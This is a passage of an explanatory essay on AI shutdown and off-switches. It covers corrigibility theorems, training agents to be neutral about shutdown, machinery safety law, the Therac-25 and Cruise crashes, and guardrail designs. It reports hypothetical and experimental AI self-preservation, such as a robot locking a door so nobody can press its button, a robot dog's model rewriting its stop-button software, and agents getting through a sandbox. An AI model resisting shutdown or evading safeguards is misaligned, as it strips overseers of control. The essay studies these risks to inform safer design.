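According to the Third Theorem, an agent with even a little patience will sometimes give up some of what it wants now to influence the button later, so the time or other resources that interfering usually takes may not always discourage it. A more patient agent will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Designers can also use these theorems to decide where to look for a solution, because an agent that leaves the button alone must break at least one of the conditions. The obvious one to break is the condition about tampering, since designers could train a robot to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough. For example, a robot that had learned never to touch its button might still lock the kitchen door to stop people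 from pressing it. The experiments on goal misgeneralisation support his doubt.

### A request to stop is evidence

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than drop it, but that preference reverses once he tells the dog to drop it. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop.

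He gives two reasons why a request could change what an agent prefers. The first is that the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. In the earlier example, the robot is 95 per cent sure its clear-out is a good idea, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. In 2,000 such cases, the clear-out would be bad in 100, and she would stop 95 of those. It would be good in the other 1,900, and she would mistakenly stop 95 of those too. So once she has told the robot to stop, there is an even chance that the clear-out is bad. Carrying on is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the robot does better to shut down.

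If she erred 20 per cent of the time, the chance that the clear-out was bad would rise only to about 17 per cent, and the robot would carry on. It would stop only if her error rate were below about 9.5 per cent. This is the same threshold as in the off-switch game, because the robot makes the same calculation, only after the person has spoken. Neth's objections therefore also apply to this part of Thorstad's reply.

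The other reason avoids that problem. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes, like the coffee robot that gained points for respecting them, may honour a request even if it thinks the request is mistaken, so it breaks Thornley's condition about tampering. Thornley would answer that designers can't be sure of instilling such an attitude. Thorstad again replies that ordinary disobedience, like his dog's, is a long way from causing a catastrophe, especially after an emphatic warning.

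He is probably right that an emphatic warning would be strong evidence for any agent that cared about people at all. But his reply works best once someone has asked the robot to stop. A robot already sure of its plan may have a reason to lock the door before anyone can ask.

### Robots with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own solution targets an assumption in his Second Theorem, that given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences often don't fit this assumption. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm offers an extra £100 a year. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would make her prefer law.

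Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather discover 4 facts than 3, whether in a short run or a long one, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. Under some further conditions, it will never give up anything to make one length more likely than another, so it has no reason to use resources to avoid shutdown.

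In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested a way to train this. Their method puts an agent through the same situation many times and gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length. The agent earns the most reward by varying the length at random and performing as well as it can within the length it chose.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* begins with gridworlds, small maps of squares on which an agent moves to collect coins. In one example, the agent shuts down after two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and always collects the most valuable coin it can reach.

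The researchers gave each agent two scores. *Neutrality* measures how evenly it varies the length of its runs:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

Here Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. *Usefulness* is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

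On gridworlds they had not seen in training, neutral agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Ordinary agents scored close to 0 for neutrality. The ordinary agents had been more useful on the training gridworlds, but to the researchers' surprise, they were less useful on the new ones. There, the neutral agents were 11 per cent more useful with one algorithm and 18 per cent more useful with the other.

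The team then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. In a harder test, the models could give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. For example, suppose a model will score 10 in a short run and 30 in a long one, and each is equally likely. It could give up 2 points to raise the chance of a long run to 80 per cent. This would raise its average score from 20 to 24 but lower its score by 2 in either run, so a neutral model should decline.

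| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After training | Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The models had never trained on gambles like these, so the result is encouraging evidence that their training carries over to new situations. But the theory calls for agents that never pay, and these models still gave paying a probability of 23 to 30 per cent. Llama also applied the lesson too broadly and became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score in runs of either length. Choosing the right option on a questionnaire is also much easier than leaving a real switch alone in the middle of a job.

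Thorstad thinks this approach improves safety but greatly reduces performance. In the example with two coins, an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4. The ideal neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet gets a perfect score for usefulness. If the farther coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off having kept the money. This ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores the effect of the button on how many coins it can reach.

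Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They reject total coins as a target because it would require the agent to prefer longer runs, the preference they are trying to remove.

How much people lose by making a robot neutral about how long it runs depends on who should decide when it stops. If the family decides when the dinner robot has finished, they lose little by having a robot that doesn't try to keep running. They would lose much more if the robot were also neutral about a flat battery, because it would then have no reason to recharge. Designers would need to make it neutral about people switching it off without making it neutral about losing power or breaking down.

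A neutral agent could also create agents that are not neutral. A reply in the comments on *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that neutrality alone doesn't rule this out, but adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that people would probably notice because a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing.

### What an off-switch costs

The case against putting an off-switch on a well-designed robot is that people will sometimes use it when they shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch, because the child can't judge whether the car is driving badly.

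Whether a switch is worth having despite such mistakes depends on how likely the robot is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. Suppose that a good action is worth 10, that the robot always obeys the switch, and that the person using it makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the action is harmful | Size of the harm | Average gain from correct stops | Average loss from mistaken stops | Value of the switch |
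|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.19 | 0.495 | −0.305 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 19 | 0.495 | 18.505 |

The middle row supports the view that a good enough robot is better without a switch. If harm is rare and mild, a slightly careless owner loses more by interrupting good work than she gains by preventing bad work. The last row shows how quickly this changes when a failure could be serious. Better design reduces the chance of harm, but the switch is still worth having if the possible harm is large enough. The owner has to estimate both the chance of harm and how severe it could be.

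Malicious use is worse than carelessness, because a hostile person may press the switch just when the robot is doing the most good. A burglar, for example, would want to switch off a robot that guards the house. A robot that can't tell who is pressing the switch can't distinguish his order from the owner's. The more often hostile people press the switch, the weaker the evidence any order gives that the robot should shut down. Restricting the switch to authorised people helps, but a visitor who sees the robot about to hurt someone may then be unable to stop it.

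People may also come to depend on the robot. If it cooks for someone who can't cook for herself, switching it off could leave her without food. A manufacturer that can stop all its robots at once could prevent a dangerous fault from spreading, but a single mistaken or malicious command would leave every customer without help. These risks are a reason to plan for a substitute before anyone needs to use the switch.

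Designers can reduce many of these drawbacks by making it less harmful to stop. The off-switch game gives being off a value of 0, but a robot that stops while a pan is on the stove may start a fire. Suppose stopping has a value of -5 instead. The robot that was 95 per cent confident would then override anyone who erred more than 5 per cent of the time, rather than 9.5 per cent. If the robot could turn off the stove before shutting down, it would have less reason to resist, and its owner would be less hesitant to switch it off.

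## How do engineers of physical machines guard against design errors?

Engineers who build presses, saws and industrial robots use both a good design and a way to stop the machine, in a fixed order, because they expect some mistakes to remain in the design.

### Safe design comes first

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to deal with risks in a set order. They must first eliminate hazards through design, or minimise the risks if they can't. They must then add protective measures, such as guards, against the risks that remain. Last, they must tell users what danger is left and what training or protective equipment they need. ISO 12100, the international standard on reducing machine risks, sets out the same three steps.

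For the dinner robot's fast arm, the designers would start with a motor too weak to injure a toddler, which protects her even if the software fails to detect her. If the robot needed a stronger motor to lift a full pot, they would add a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes near, but this works only if the sensor detects the child. A printed warning to keep children out of the kitchen would come last, because it works only if people read it and act on it.

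The engineering profession agrees with LeCun and Pinker that safety begins with design. It also requires an emergency stop on most machines, but manufacturers can't use one to replace other protections, such as a guard over a blade. The Regulation calls emergency stops "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", and ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, takes the same position.

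A stop button only helps if someone presses it, as a death near Boston shows. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies stop dangerous technology, including AI, describes the case. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator and got caught in the steps, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

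The European Union's rules for the emergency stop are specific:

- People must be able to see it, recognise it and reach it quickly.
- It must work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in.
- It must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks.
- Once someone has used it, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

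A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the risk. Portable hand-held machines are also exempt. Neither exemption is based on how carefully the manufacturer worked.

Another principle in the Regulation supports the case for careful design. Its safety requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so a robot arm too small and weak to hurt anyone would not need an emergency stop. But the manufacturer must establish that the hazard is absent through a risk assessment, which must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

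These rules don't cover cars, many household appliances, or software with no moving parts, such as an agent that edits code. They might not cover the dinner robot either.

### Machines that learn

Risk assessment is harder when a machine changes after it is sold. The European Union has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including those that keep learning. Manufacturers must assess the hazards such a machine has when it is sold and those they can foresee from the way it is meant to develop. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone gives the command.

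The duties on correction and stopping resemble parts of corrigibility, the standard that Soares and colleagues set for AI agents. But they concern how engineers build the machine rather than what it prefers, so a press can meet them without any disposition to cooperate.

The Regulation has even stricter rules for machine learning that performs safety functions, such as detecting a person near a blade. It puts self-learning safety components on a list of products that combine a serious potential risk with a further problem, such as a lack of standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. These products must go through special assessment procedures. Chainsaws are on a different list because, although they are also dangerous, engineers understand them well.

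### Six overdoses from the Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong from lawsuits and government records.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. In X-ray mode, the electron beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then evened them out but absorbed most of them, so this mode needed about 100 times more beam current than electron mode. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam for X-ray treatment, or a set of magnets that spread the electrons out for electron treatment. The danger was that the current could be set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons.

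Manufacturers traditionally guarded against design errors with interlocks, devices that physically stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the later Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. Its safety analysis then apparently left out the software, on the grounds that testing had reduced programming errors. The analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the number.

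In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. The program took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it checked for changes only while setting the first of them, so it missed her correction. One part of the program positioned the turntable for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

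The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine then shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again as the patient was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later.

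AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. It depended on how fast she typed, so a tester who entered the data slowly would never have found it.

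An off-switch could not have prevented the first burst of radiation, which was over before anyone knew about it. Even the machine's automatic shut-off took about 0.3 seconds. But people could have stopped the machine before the second burst, and between the first patient and the second. They didn't, because they believed it was safe. The operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

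AECL had encouraged that belief. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. It never reproduced the supposed fault. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed unexplained burns, the hospital dismissed the possibility of an overdose, and its physicist cited AECL's claim as a reason.

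### The same bug in an older machine

The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. After the accidents in Tyler, he worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were triggering the bug. Leveson and Turner describe the error as merely a nuisance on that machine because the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

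Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 comes close to a controlled experiment. Both machines had the same software error, but only the Therac-25, which lacked independent hardware safety circuits, injured patients. The Therac-20's circuits worked even before anyone knew about the bug, because they checked for a dangerous state of the beam regardless of its cause.

AECL eventually added a circuit that cut off the Therac-25's beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level, and a separate device to check the turntable. Leveson and Turner quote an official at the US Food and Drug Administration who could not say with certainty that AECL had found every software problem that might result in an improper dose, but who was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophes. His claim is more modest than a claim that the design is correct, and much easier to support.

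Protection against design errors depends on safeguards that fail independently of the parts they guard. Suppose a machine's software makes a dangerous error in 1 job out of 10,000, and its guard fails 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in 1 job out of 10 million. But if just 1 in 100 of the software errors also disables the guard, both fail in about 1 job out of 900,000, or 11 times as often. Making the guard more reliable would barely help, because most of the double failures come from software errors that disable it.

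Manufacturers have continued to make hardware backups less independent of software. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software often controls the backups that remain.

The Therac-25 accidents are a good argument for a second safeguard, but they were not typical software accidents. Leveson and Turner point out that most accidents involving computers come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and conditions the designers failed to provide for, rather than from coding errors. The dinner robot's score had this kind of error.

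### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of an unoccupied driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
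|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find it already moving |
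| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

She survived with serious injuries. The car dragged her while carrying out a safety measure. Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, which in this case meant leaving the traffic lane and stopping. This would have been sensible after a minor scrape.

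According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, which part of it had hit her, and its own position. Koopman adds that the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area where it struck her. But one of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

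Exponent reported no hardware or software failure. The car therefore seems to have been "correctly designed" in the narrow sense that every component worked as designed, but the design itself was at fault. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff, who were watching within seconds. He suspects that Cruise programmed it to move so quickly because stalled robotaxis had blocked traffic and brought the company bad publicity.

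Some of Cruise's staff defended the design, using the phrase "insane hypothetical" and saying that nobody could have expected the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash. They have a point, since few people would list this exact sequence as a hazard. But a rule that the car must not move after a collision until someone has checked around and under it would have covered this sequence and thousands of others. A rule about wheel slip did stop the taxi when the woman's legs made its wheels start to slip, even though the car never identified her. Without that rule, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

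Stopping the rest of the fleet took much longer. Cruise kept its other cars on the road, and its chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had dragged the woman. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time of such meetings. A regulator can stop a company's whole fleet, but it depends on being told what the machines have done.

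### When stopping is dangerous

The taxi should have stayed where it was, but staying still is not always safe. A car stopped on a railway crossing needs to move. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. Stopping an escalator without good reason can injure its riders.

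Under the European Union's rules, an emergency stop may trigger protective movements as well as halt the machine. A loss of power must not cause a hazard, and the machine must not drop a part or anything it is holding. The energy to the motors must normally be cut once the machine has stopped, but designers may keep it on if the work requires it and the machine monitors and maintains the stop.

A humanoid robot that balances on two legs makes the difficulty obvious, because it needs power to stay upright. Suppose such a robot is 1.7 metres tall and topples like a rigid pole when someone cuts the power. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height, the top of its head hits the floor at a speed of

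√(3*gL*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

or about 25 kilometres an hour. A robot whose joints go limp would crumple and land more slowly, but it could still crush a child standing next to it. An emergency stop that simply disconnected the battery would conflict with the rule against creating additional risks.

A better stop would make the robot kneel before it loses power. But kneeling takes time and relies on the same sensors and balance software that may have caused the emergency. The robot could also kneel on someone, much as the taxi pulled over with someone underneath it. A designer could add a separate switch that cuts the power at once, for cases where a fall is the lesser danger, but the person stopping the robot would then have to decide which stop to use.

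Under the usual order of measures, engineers would look at the design first. If the family only needs a robot that cooks, its makers can put it on a low, heavy base with wheels that will stand still without power. This removes the danger of falling and makes the off-switch safer to use. A robot that has to climb stairs may not be able to use such a base.

### What the law requires of AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Perez quotes it, also requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act requires organisations that use these systems to suspend them in some circumstances.

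This is much vaguer than the rules for machinery. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence they need and when the system may start again. The Machinery Regulation at least specifies that releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. It can be more precise partly because a press has an obvious safe state, with its moving parts at rest, while an AI system halfway through transferring a company's payroll may not have one.

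Other laws require less. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including some from companies, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping.

He also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the obstacle depended on the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. For physical harms, including those from vehicles and robots, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means to stop the system.

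That last result counts against the assumption that there will always be a way to switch a system off. But the database contains only reported incidents, so the result isn't an accident rate. Language models also classified the incidents, and deciding whether anyone could have stopped a system takes judgement.

Even when a stop works, it may be much broader than anyone wanted. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed that the evidence justified the order, and it did not fully restore access until 1 July. Perez uses the case to argue that having the technical means to stop a system does not settle who should stop it or on what grounds.

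### A press does not avoid its stop button

Machine safety is a good model for AI in several respects. The Therac-25 shows the value of a safeguard that doesn't depend on the software it guards against. This applies directly to robots that run on language models. Palisade's robot dog had no such safeguard, because the model controlling it could rewrite the software behind the stop button.

The engineering model is weaker for machines that can act against their safeguards, because engineers can usually assume that a machine won't look for gaps in them. Even when carmakers cheated on emissions tests, people devised the scheme, not the cars. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, as Perez puts it, but a capable agent can work out how people intend to stop it and try to prevent them.

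The earlier result depends heavily on that assumption. When the failures were independent, the software and the guard both failed in 1 job out of 10 million. Suppose instead that the software error is a bad plan, and that half of these plans include a way around the guard. Both then fail in about 1 job out of 20,000. The guard only halves the danger, even though it still works 999 times out of 1,000 when the robot isn't trying to get around it. Its manufacturer would probably have tested it under those conditions.

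Hazards are also harder to list for a general-purpose machine. The European Union expects a manufacturer to begin by setting out the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse. This is reasonable for a press, which does one thing in one place. Cruise's engineers missed an important case even though their car had a fairly narrow job. A household robot that will attempt anything its owner asks has no "defined task" to stay within unless its makers give it one, which would make it less useful.

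Engineers of physical robots can avoid much of this problem by limiting how much harm a robot is able to do, rather than listing the possible causes of harm. A weak, slow arm can't break anyone's ribs, whatever commands its software sends. It could still put medicine in the soup by mistake, so this approach protects people from impacts better than from a robot's errors about the world.

Software agents have no single quantity like force or speed that a designer can cap. The nearest equivalent is restricting what an agent can reach, such as the internet, a bank account or the tools for changing its own records. Such limits could block many kinds of harm at once, including some that nobody has thought of. OpenAI ran its agents without internet access, but the barrier was itself software, and the agents found a way through it to Hugging Face.

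## Can harm be ruled out by construction?

Some researchers hope to build machines that cannot cause certain harms, whatever people ask them to do and whatever goals they learned in training. If they succeed, the careful-design argument will no longer depend on engineers foreseeing what a machine will try to do.

Their designs are easier to compare using a single rule, that the dinner robot must never press on a person with more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag of rice. The number is an example, and a real limit would depend on the part of the body. Few safety rules are simpler, so a design that can't guarantee this one probably can't guarantee that nobody gets hurt.

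### LeCun's objective-driven robot

LeCun wants machines that plan their actions under fixed rules. LeCun (2022) set out the design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He now calls it objective-driven AI, and LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, presented it as a route to systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". Slides by LeCun (2023) break the design into parts. In the dinner robot, they would work like this:

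1. Perception software turns camera images into an estimate of the state of the kitchen, including where the toddler is.
2. The world model predicts the state that each possible sequence of movements would lead to.
3. A task objective gives each predicted state a cost, which is higher the further the state is from what the family asked for.
4. Guardrail objectives, which never change, add a cost to any predicted state that breaks a rule.
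5. A module called the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, and the robot carries it out.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the modules are differentiable. The software can therefore calculate how a small change in a movement would change its cost, and improve a plan gradually instead of trying movements at random.

Suppose the robot has to carry a bowl past the toddler, and the guardrail adds a penalty of 1,000 to any movement with a predicted force above 50 newtons.

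| Movement | Task cost | Predicted force on the toddler | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and straight | 2 | 120 newtons | 1,002 |
| Slow and straight | 5 | 40 newtons | 5 |
| Around the toddler | 7 | 0 newtons | 7 |

The robot follows a written rule that makes it move slowly and straight. This rule has an advantage over training a robot to behave well, because the robot applies it every time it chooses a movement, while a trained robot may have learned some other rule that happened to fit its training.

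But the robot applies the rule to the force it predicts. If its world model underestimates forces by a third, the movement it chose will press on the toddler with 60 newtons. The designers could allow for this by setting the limit at 25 newtons, which would protect her even if the true force were twice the prediction. Lowering the limit won't help if the cameras miss her, because the robot will then predict zero force on her for every movement.

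A world model that is accurate enough for a weak search may not be accurate enough for a powerful one, because a powerful search is more likely to find its errors. Suppose the world model wrongly clears 1 in 1,000 of the movements that break the rule, and that its errors are independent. If the actor considers five forbidden movements that are quicker than any safe one, the chance that at least one is wrongly cleared is about 0.5 per cent. If it considers 5,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent, and the robot will choose a wrongly cleared movement because it is quicker.

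Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe. Errors can enter when the system observes, remembers or predicts the world, or when it evaluates or carries out a plan, and they can persist when it learns from the results. For example, a robot that bumps a sleeping child and hears no complaint might record the movement as harmless.

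*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving world-model predictions a larger role in language-model agents' decisions did not steadily improve safety. Using predictions to constrain what the agents could do gave useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied between models and environments. This approach could also reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and it needed much more computing. The agents were language models with a predictor attached, so the results are evidence about only one part of LeCun's design.

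LeCun's paper divides the cost that a machine tries to minimise into a part that learns and a hard-wired part, the *intrinsic cost*. He suggests that the intrinsic cost could include social drives, such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. In a critique of the paper, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that such a design might lead to controllable and kind machines, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. Force is easy to include in the intrinsic cost because a sensor can measure it, but pain is much harder. If the robot judged pain by people's facial expressions, it could lower its cost by working where it couldn't see their faces.

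He also wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can change it. This would stop a robot from gradually relaxing its own rules. But if 50 newtons turned out to be too much for a baby's hand, somebody would have to change the limit. LeCun himself argued in 2019 that people should update a machine's objective whenever bad effects emerge. The two positions are consistent only if the manufacturer, but not the robot, can replace the guardrail.

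If the guardrails limit force but don't stop an objective-driven robot from blocking access to its off-switch, the robot also has the same reason as the coffee robot to lock the kitchen door, which is to keep people from switching it off before it finishes its task.

### An AI with no goals of its own

LeCun would control an AI agent's goals with guardrails, but Bengio, who moderated the 2019 debate, would now prefer not to build an agent with goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that current training methods can produce agents with goals nobody specified, including self-preservation. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, without pursuing goals in the world.

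A Scientist AI could check the movements of a robot that cooks dinner, though it could not cook dinner itself. Before each movement, the robot's software would request the probability that the movement will press on someone with more than 50 newtons of force. A gate would block the movement if the probability was above a threshold that people had chosen. Bengio and his colleagues suggest this kind of use, as a guardrail on agents that others build despite the risks. A predictor with no goals has no reason to bias its estimates to get dinner ready sooner, whereas a planner that checked its own work might.

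One objection is that people will attach a Scientist AI to systems that act. A short program could query it for the movement that would get dinner on the table soonest, make that movement, and repeat. The combination would pursue a goal even though the predictor had none, and would closely resemble LeCun's architecture, with a world model, an objective and a search. Bengio and his colleagues observe that leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building agents, so somebody would very probably write this program.

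This is a good reason to doubt that a Scientist AI would stay free of goals in practice. It isn't a reason to avoid using one as a guard, because companies that are building agents anyway would be better off with a checker that has no stake in the outcome. However, an agent that plans well and proposes thousands of quick movements is likely to find one that the guard wrongly approves.

A guard that can only refuse may also act too late. If a heavy arm is already moving towards the toddler, blocking its next command won't cancel its momentum. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes guardrails that draw on control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and account for long-term consequences. In simulated driving, runs failed 55.6 per cent of the time with a short-sighted guardrail and 18.8 per cent with the new method. A version with privileged information still failed in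 13.2 per cent of runs, so better information alone would not have removed most of the failures. The new method's two-thirds reduction in failures is a large improvement, but it is far from ruling them out.

### A proof about a robot arm

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, Bengio and Omohundro, want stronger evidence than a good test record. They point out that testers can miss serious faults, and that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Their history of bridge-building also complicates Pinker's remark that engineers just call it building bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

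Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects the world, including what its designers are unsure of.
- The **safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

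This kind of world model should ideally be open to human inspection. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret, which is closer to what LeCun has in mind, ranks near the bottom of their scale.

The force rule is simple enough to show what such a proof might look like. Suppose an arm of mass *m* moves at speed *v* and hits part of a person that gives way like a spring of stiffness *k*. The person stays put, and the motor cuts out on contact. At the moment of greatest force *F*, all the arm's energy of motion has gone into the spring:

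½*mv*² = *F*²/2*k*, so *F* = *v*√(*mk*)

If the arm has a mass of 4 kilograms and the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, the force is 200 times the speed. A governor that limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second therefore keeps the force to 50 newtons.

The proof holds whatever the planning software tells the arm to do, even if the software has a bug, follows a burglar's instructions, or learned the wrong goal in training. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that their approach doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI or whether anyone can interpret it.

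But the proof assumes a mass, a stiffness and a stationary person. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails but the governor still works perfectly.

| What differs from the world model | Greatest force |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 newtons |
| The arm is carrying a 2.25-kilogram pot | 62.5 newtons |
| It hits the forehead, which is four times as stiff | 100 newtons |
| The toddler runs into it at 1 metre per second | Up to 250 newtons |

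Designers could put all these cases into the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the verifier to check every one, so nobody has to predict what a toddler will do next. The arm would have to move more slowly if the model included the pot and the forehead. If it also included a running toddler, no speed limit would work, because even a stationary arm could press on her with up to 200 newtons when she ran into it.

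The verifier's failure to find a proof would be useful to the designers, who could then pad the arm or change the rule to cover only forces that the robot causes. Changing the rule would require a formal definition of "cause". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, though theoretical proposals exist.

### What the proof assumes

Errors in an approximate model matter less if they all make the robot more cautious. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains this using the set of situations that are actually safe. A robot that stays within an approximation of this set is safe if the approximation lies entirely inside the set. If the approximation extends beyond it, the robot may do harm without breaking any rule. The governor's limit of 0.25 metres per second is just below the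 true limit when the arm's hand is empty. Once the arm picks up the pot, the true limit falls to 0.2, so the governor allows dangerous speeds.

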